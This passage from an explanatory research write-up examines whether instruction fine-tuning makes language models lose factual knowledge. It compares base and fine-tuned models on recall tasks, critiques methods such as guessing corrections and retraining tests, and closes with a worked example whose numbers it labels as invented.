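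Placeholders can also fail because the strange text confuses the model. Examples from an unrelated subject are more natural, but they may still help recall, since any factual question could prompt the model to retrieve facts. If both kinds of example restore the score, a format problem becomes more likely. If only same-subject examples do, disturbed recall becomes more likely, provided the examples don't leak answers.

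To test whether fine-tuning has changed how a model uses examples, researchers need a task that no stored fact can help with. They could invent a rule, such as labelling words "foo" if they contain a double letter and "bar" if they don't, and give the base and fine-tuned models the same solved examples. If the fine-tuned model learns the rule as well as the base model does, a general change in how it uses examples is unlikely to explain a large *D*, but a change that affects only factual questions still could.

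### Each model's own prompt and a shared one

Chat models are trained with a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends, which a raw pretrained model has not learned. Testing each model with its usual prompt is fair in one sense, but then both the weights and the prompt differ. Using the same prompt for both models isolates the effect of the weights, though that prompt may suit one model better.

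Khalil and Mourad tested recall for a competition in which models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up. They asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, and accepted answers within 5% of the true value. They sampled 8 to 12 answers per question and scored the most common one. They also recorded the share of questions for which at least one sample was correct, which they call the ceiling.

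| Areas of 100 places | Base, plain text | Fine-tuned, chat template | Fine-tuned, same plain text | Ceiling: base → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The two fine-tuned Gemma 3 models did about equally badly with either prompt, so an unsuitable template does not explain their low scores. The answers were single numbers that a program could easily read, and a random number would rarely fall within 5% of the right one. For Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo, the differences are small enough to be sampling error on 100 questions. The effect of instruction tuning on recall therefore varies between models, even within one family.

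Khalil and Mourad conclude from the fall in the ceiling for Gemma 3 27B that the fine-tuned model "forgot facts it learned", but this goes further than their evidence. The ceiling could fall steeply because right answers became less probable, even if none vanished from the weights. In ten samples, an answer with a 20% chance per sample will appear at least once 89% of the time, but an answer with a 2% chance will do so only 18% of the time. They also attribute the fall to the shared plain-text prompt, although the 69% is listed in their table as a result from the chat template.

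They also ran their full system, which used worked examples, on six kinds of fact. Changing only the weights from base to fine-tuned lowered scores by 8.5 points for both Gemma 3 models, by 1.6 for Mistral Nemo and not at all for Gemma 2. If format were the only problem, the examples should have removed the deficit in Gemma 3, but they did not. We can't calculate *D* from these results without matching zero-shot scores.

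They agree with an older and larger comparison, *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024), which tested 35 pretrained and 14 fine-tuned models on 20,000 facts of 50 kinds. Each prompt gave 50 solved pairs and then the subject being tested, with no instructions, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The models ranked 100 possible answers by probability. The fine-tuned models almost always scored below their base models, and most of the facts they got right were ones their base models also got right.

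This deficit counts against the view that fine-tuning usually leaves all knowledge intact and retrievable with worked examples, because unreadable answers and lucky guesses cannot explain it. A weaker ability to use examples could explain some of it, since the models had to infer each question from a bare list. Khalil and Mourad's results make that less likely to be the full explanation, because their prompts stated the question ("The total area of Lake Victoria is"). Neither study tried to recover the missing facts by retraining, so neither shows whether the models had lost them.

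### Comparing question by question

Harmon and colleagues applied their count of switched answers to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of further training, on about 100 sets of questions. From the share of questions that switched from right to wrong, *F*, they subtracted an estimate of the switches due to guessing:

$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(0,\; F - \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{c-1}\right)$$

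Here *a* is accuracy and *c* is the number of options. If a model scores 70% both before and after training on four-option questions, and 12% of its answers switch from right to wrong, the correction subtracts 3 points and leaves 9% counted as forgotten. Average accuracy would show no change. Questions that switch from wrong to right get the same kind of correction.

The table shows some of their results, as percentages of all questions.

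| Model before → after training | Main kind of training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Instruct | Instructions | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → Instruct | Instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Coder | Computer code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → QwQ | Reasoning | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct → LIMO | Reasoning, small dataset | 2.6% | 6.2% |
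| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenMath2 | Mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

After correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B answered 54.5% of questions correctly before instruction tuning and 55.1% afterwards. Although the average barely changed, the tuned model answered incorrectly about a fifth of the questions it had previously got right. Forgetting was usually lower in larger models, and training on a mix of subjects caused less of it than training on mathematics or code alone.

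The study's liberal arts and science and technology categories are better evidence about factual knowledge than its "culture" category. They cover dozens of MMLU subjects, while "culture" contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% in culture, its largest loss, compared with 7.6% in liberal arts and 5.9% in science and technology.

The correction also subtracts too few chance switches when a model guesses on the same questions in both tests. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for a score of 70%. If it retakes the test with no training in between, 7.5% of its answers will switch from right to wrong by chance (40% × ¼ × ¾). The formula subtracts only 3 points, so the unchanged model would seem to have forgotten 4.5%. The error is probably smaller in practice, because real models do not guess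 so randomly. Intellect-2, which barely changed in training, showed forgetting of 1.3%.

Harmon and colleagues checked their results against a stricter measure, which counted a switch only if it occurred in two separate runs, and the two measures agreed closely. Another simple safeguard would be to test the base model twice and subtract the switches between those tests, since changing the prompt alone can switch many answers, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K test.

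Some switches may have reflected only a change in answer format. For example, some models trained on code answered with a number when the options were numbers, although the prompt asked for a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract badly formatted answers. This reduced the apparent forgetting of the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but did not change the overall trends. Because they gave the instruction-tuned models no examples, they could not tell which lost answers a few examples would have restored.

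### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Brief retraining on some facts can bring back others, as in the biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

Results on database codes suggest that this method works as intended for real facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400 codes and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Only 22 of these became correct at any point in 20 passes through the training data. Nearly all the improvement was among the roughly 40 codes that the model had already produced at least once in 50 samples.

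Training on one set of codes therefore did little to teach the model another set, but it did help the model recall some codes it already partly knew, so it is important to retrain the base model in the same way. If this also raises the base model's score, the fine-tuned model should count as fully recovered only if it reaches that higher score.

The speed of relearning can also indicate retained knowledge. In a second experiment on 800 medical codes, the model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn codes for which it had latent knowledge and 11.4 passes to learn the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how common the codes were. If a fine-tuned model relearns missing facts much faster than it learns equally common facts it never knew, it has probably kept some trace of the missing facts. However, fast relearning doesn't show that the model could have given the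 answers before relearning them.

The same study's forgetting figure shows why researchers should repeat such measurements after fine-tuning. The model failed at least once on 24 of the 43 codes it knew at the start, but that count would include even a code it got right again after the next pass. The researchers took the 50 samples only before fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether the model still had latent knowledge of those 24 codes.

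Retraining can use ordinary text instead of questions and answers. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on instructions for ten passes through the data. They saved copies along the way and briefly trained each one on about 40,000 passages of web text to return it to the style of pretraining. They chose passages that the original model predicted well, which were therefore probably in its pretraining data, so that this training would add little new knowledge.

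Copies saved early in fine-tuning returned to or slightly exceeded the base model's scores on MMLU and school science questions. Later copies improved but stayed below the base model's scores. Zhang and colleagues call the early losses "pseudo forgetting" and the later ones "actual forgetting". All the MMLU scores were between roughly 41% and 47%, so the differences were small.

The early result supports retention, although scores above the base model's suggest that the web text or the instructions also taught the models something useful. The later result is less conclusive, because the facts may remain even if one method did not bring them back. Zhang and colleagues gave every copy the same small amount of web text, and copies that had moved further from the base model may have needed more, or a different kind. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary text can even make the form of answers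 worse. When they mixed encyclopedia-style passages into Llama 3.1 8B's medical fine-tuning, it scored 32.9% exact match on TriviaQA, compared with 44.0% without them.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes a pretrained model on legal questions with long, explained answers. Researchers then ask both models for the opening years of 1,000 little-known bridges that do not appear in the fine-tuning data. The base model scores 70% without examples and 74% with eight. The fine-tuned model scores 35% and 62%, so *D* is 23 points.

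Few guesses at a year would be right, so most of the fine-tuned model's 27-point gain must come from stored knowledge. The four scores do not show what had kept that knowledge out of the zero-shot answers, or how much more is missing. The researchers therefore run the other tests:

| Test | Invented result | How it moves the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the fine-tuned model's zero-shot replies by hand | 50% give the right year, not 35% | Form explains 15 points of the shortfall |
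| Rank 100 possible years, no examples | Base 80%, fine-tuned 68% | Form is not the only problem |
| Use the fine-tuned model's chat template, no examples | 44% | The unfamiliar prompt caused part of the format problem |
| Give eight examples about invented bridges | 51% | Examples of form alone correct the form and little else |
| Give eight real bridges with wrong years | 61% | The other 11 points are unlikely to come from the years in the examples, so disturbed recall becomes more likely |
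| Teach both models an invented rule with examples | Base 71%, fine-tuned 70% | A change in example use becomes unlikely |
| Retrain both on 500 bridges and test the other 500 | Base 75%, fine-tuned 69% | Recall was worse than the few-shot score suggested, and 6 points are still missing |
| Check which of those 500 answers are missing | Of 350 that the base model had right twice, the retrained base model misses 6 and the retrained fine-tuned model misses 30 | Some loss becomes more likely |

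When the researchers read the replies by hand, they count a year only if the model clearly gives it as its answer. Otherwise, a reply that listed several years would get credit for a guess.

Format therefore accounts for about 15 points, the fine-tuned model's rise from 35% to 50%. Examples from the same subject add another 12 points by helping it recall answers, and retraining restores about 7 more. The remaining 6 points may be lost knowledge. With 500 questions, that gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is probably real but could be quite small. The 23-point difference in few-shot gains does not match any of these amounts.

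Other results would have changed the verdict. If the hand count had found the right year in 70% of the zero-shot replies, little would be left for disturbed recall or lost knowledge to explain. If the fine-tuned model had learned the invented rule much less well than the base model, its 62% with examples would probably understate what it knew. If retraining had left its score at 62%, the case for lost knowledge would be stronger but still not conclusive, because Palit and colleagues recovered facts by removing a single direction of change from a model's weights, which the researchers in this example have not tried.
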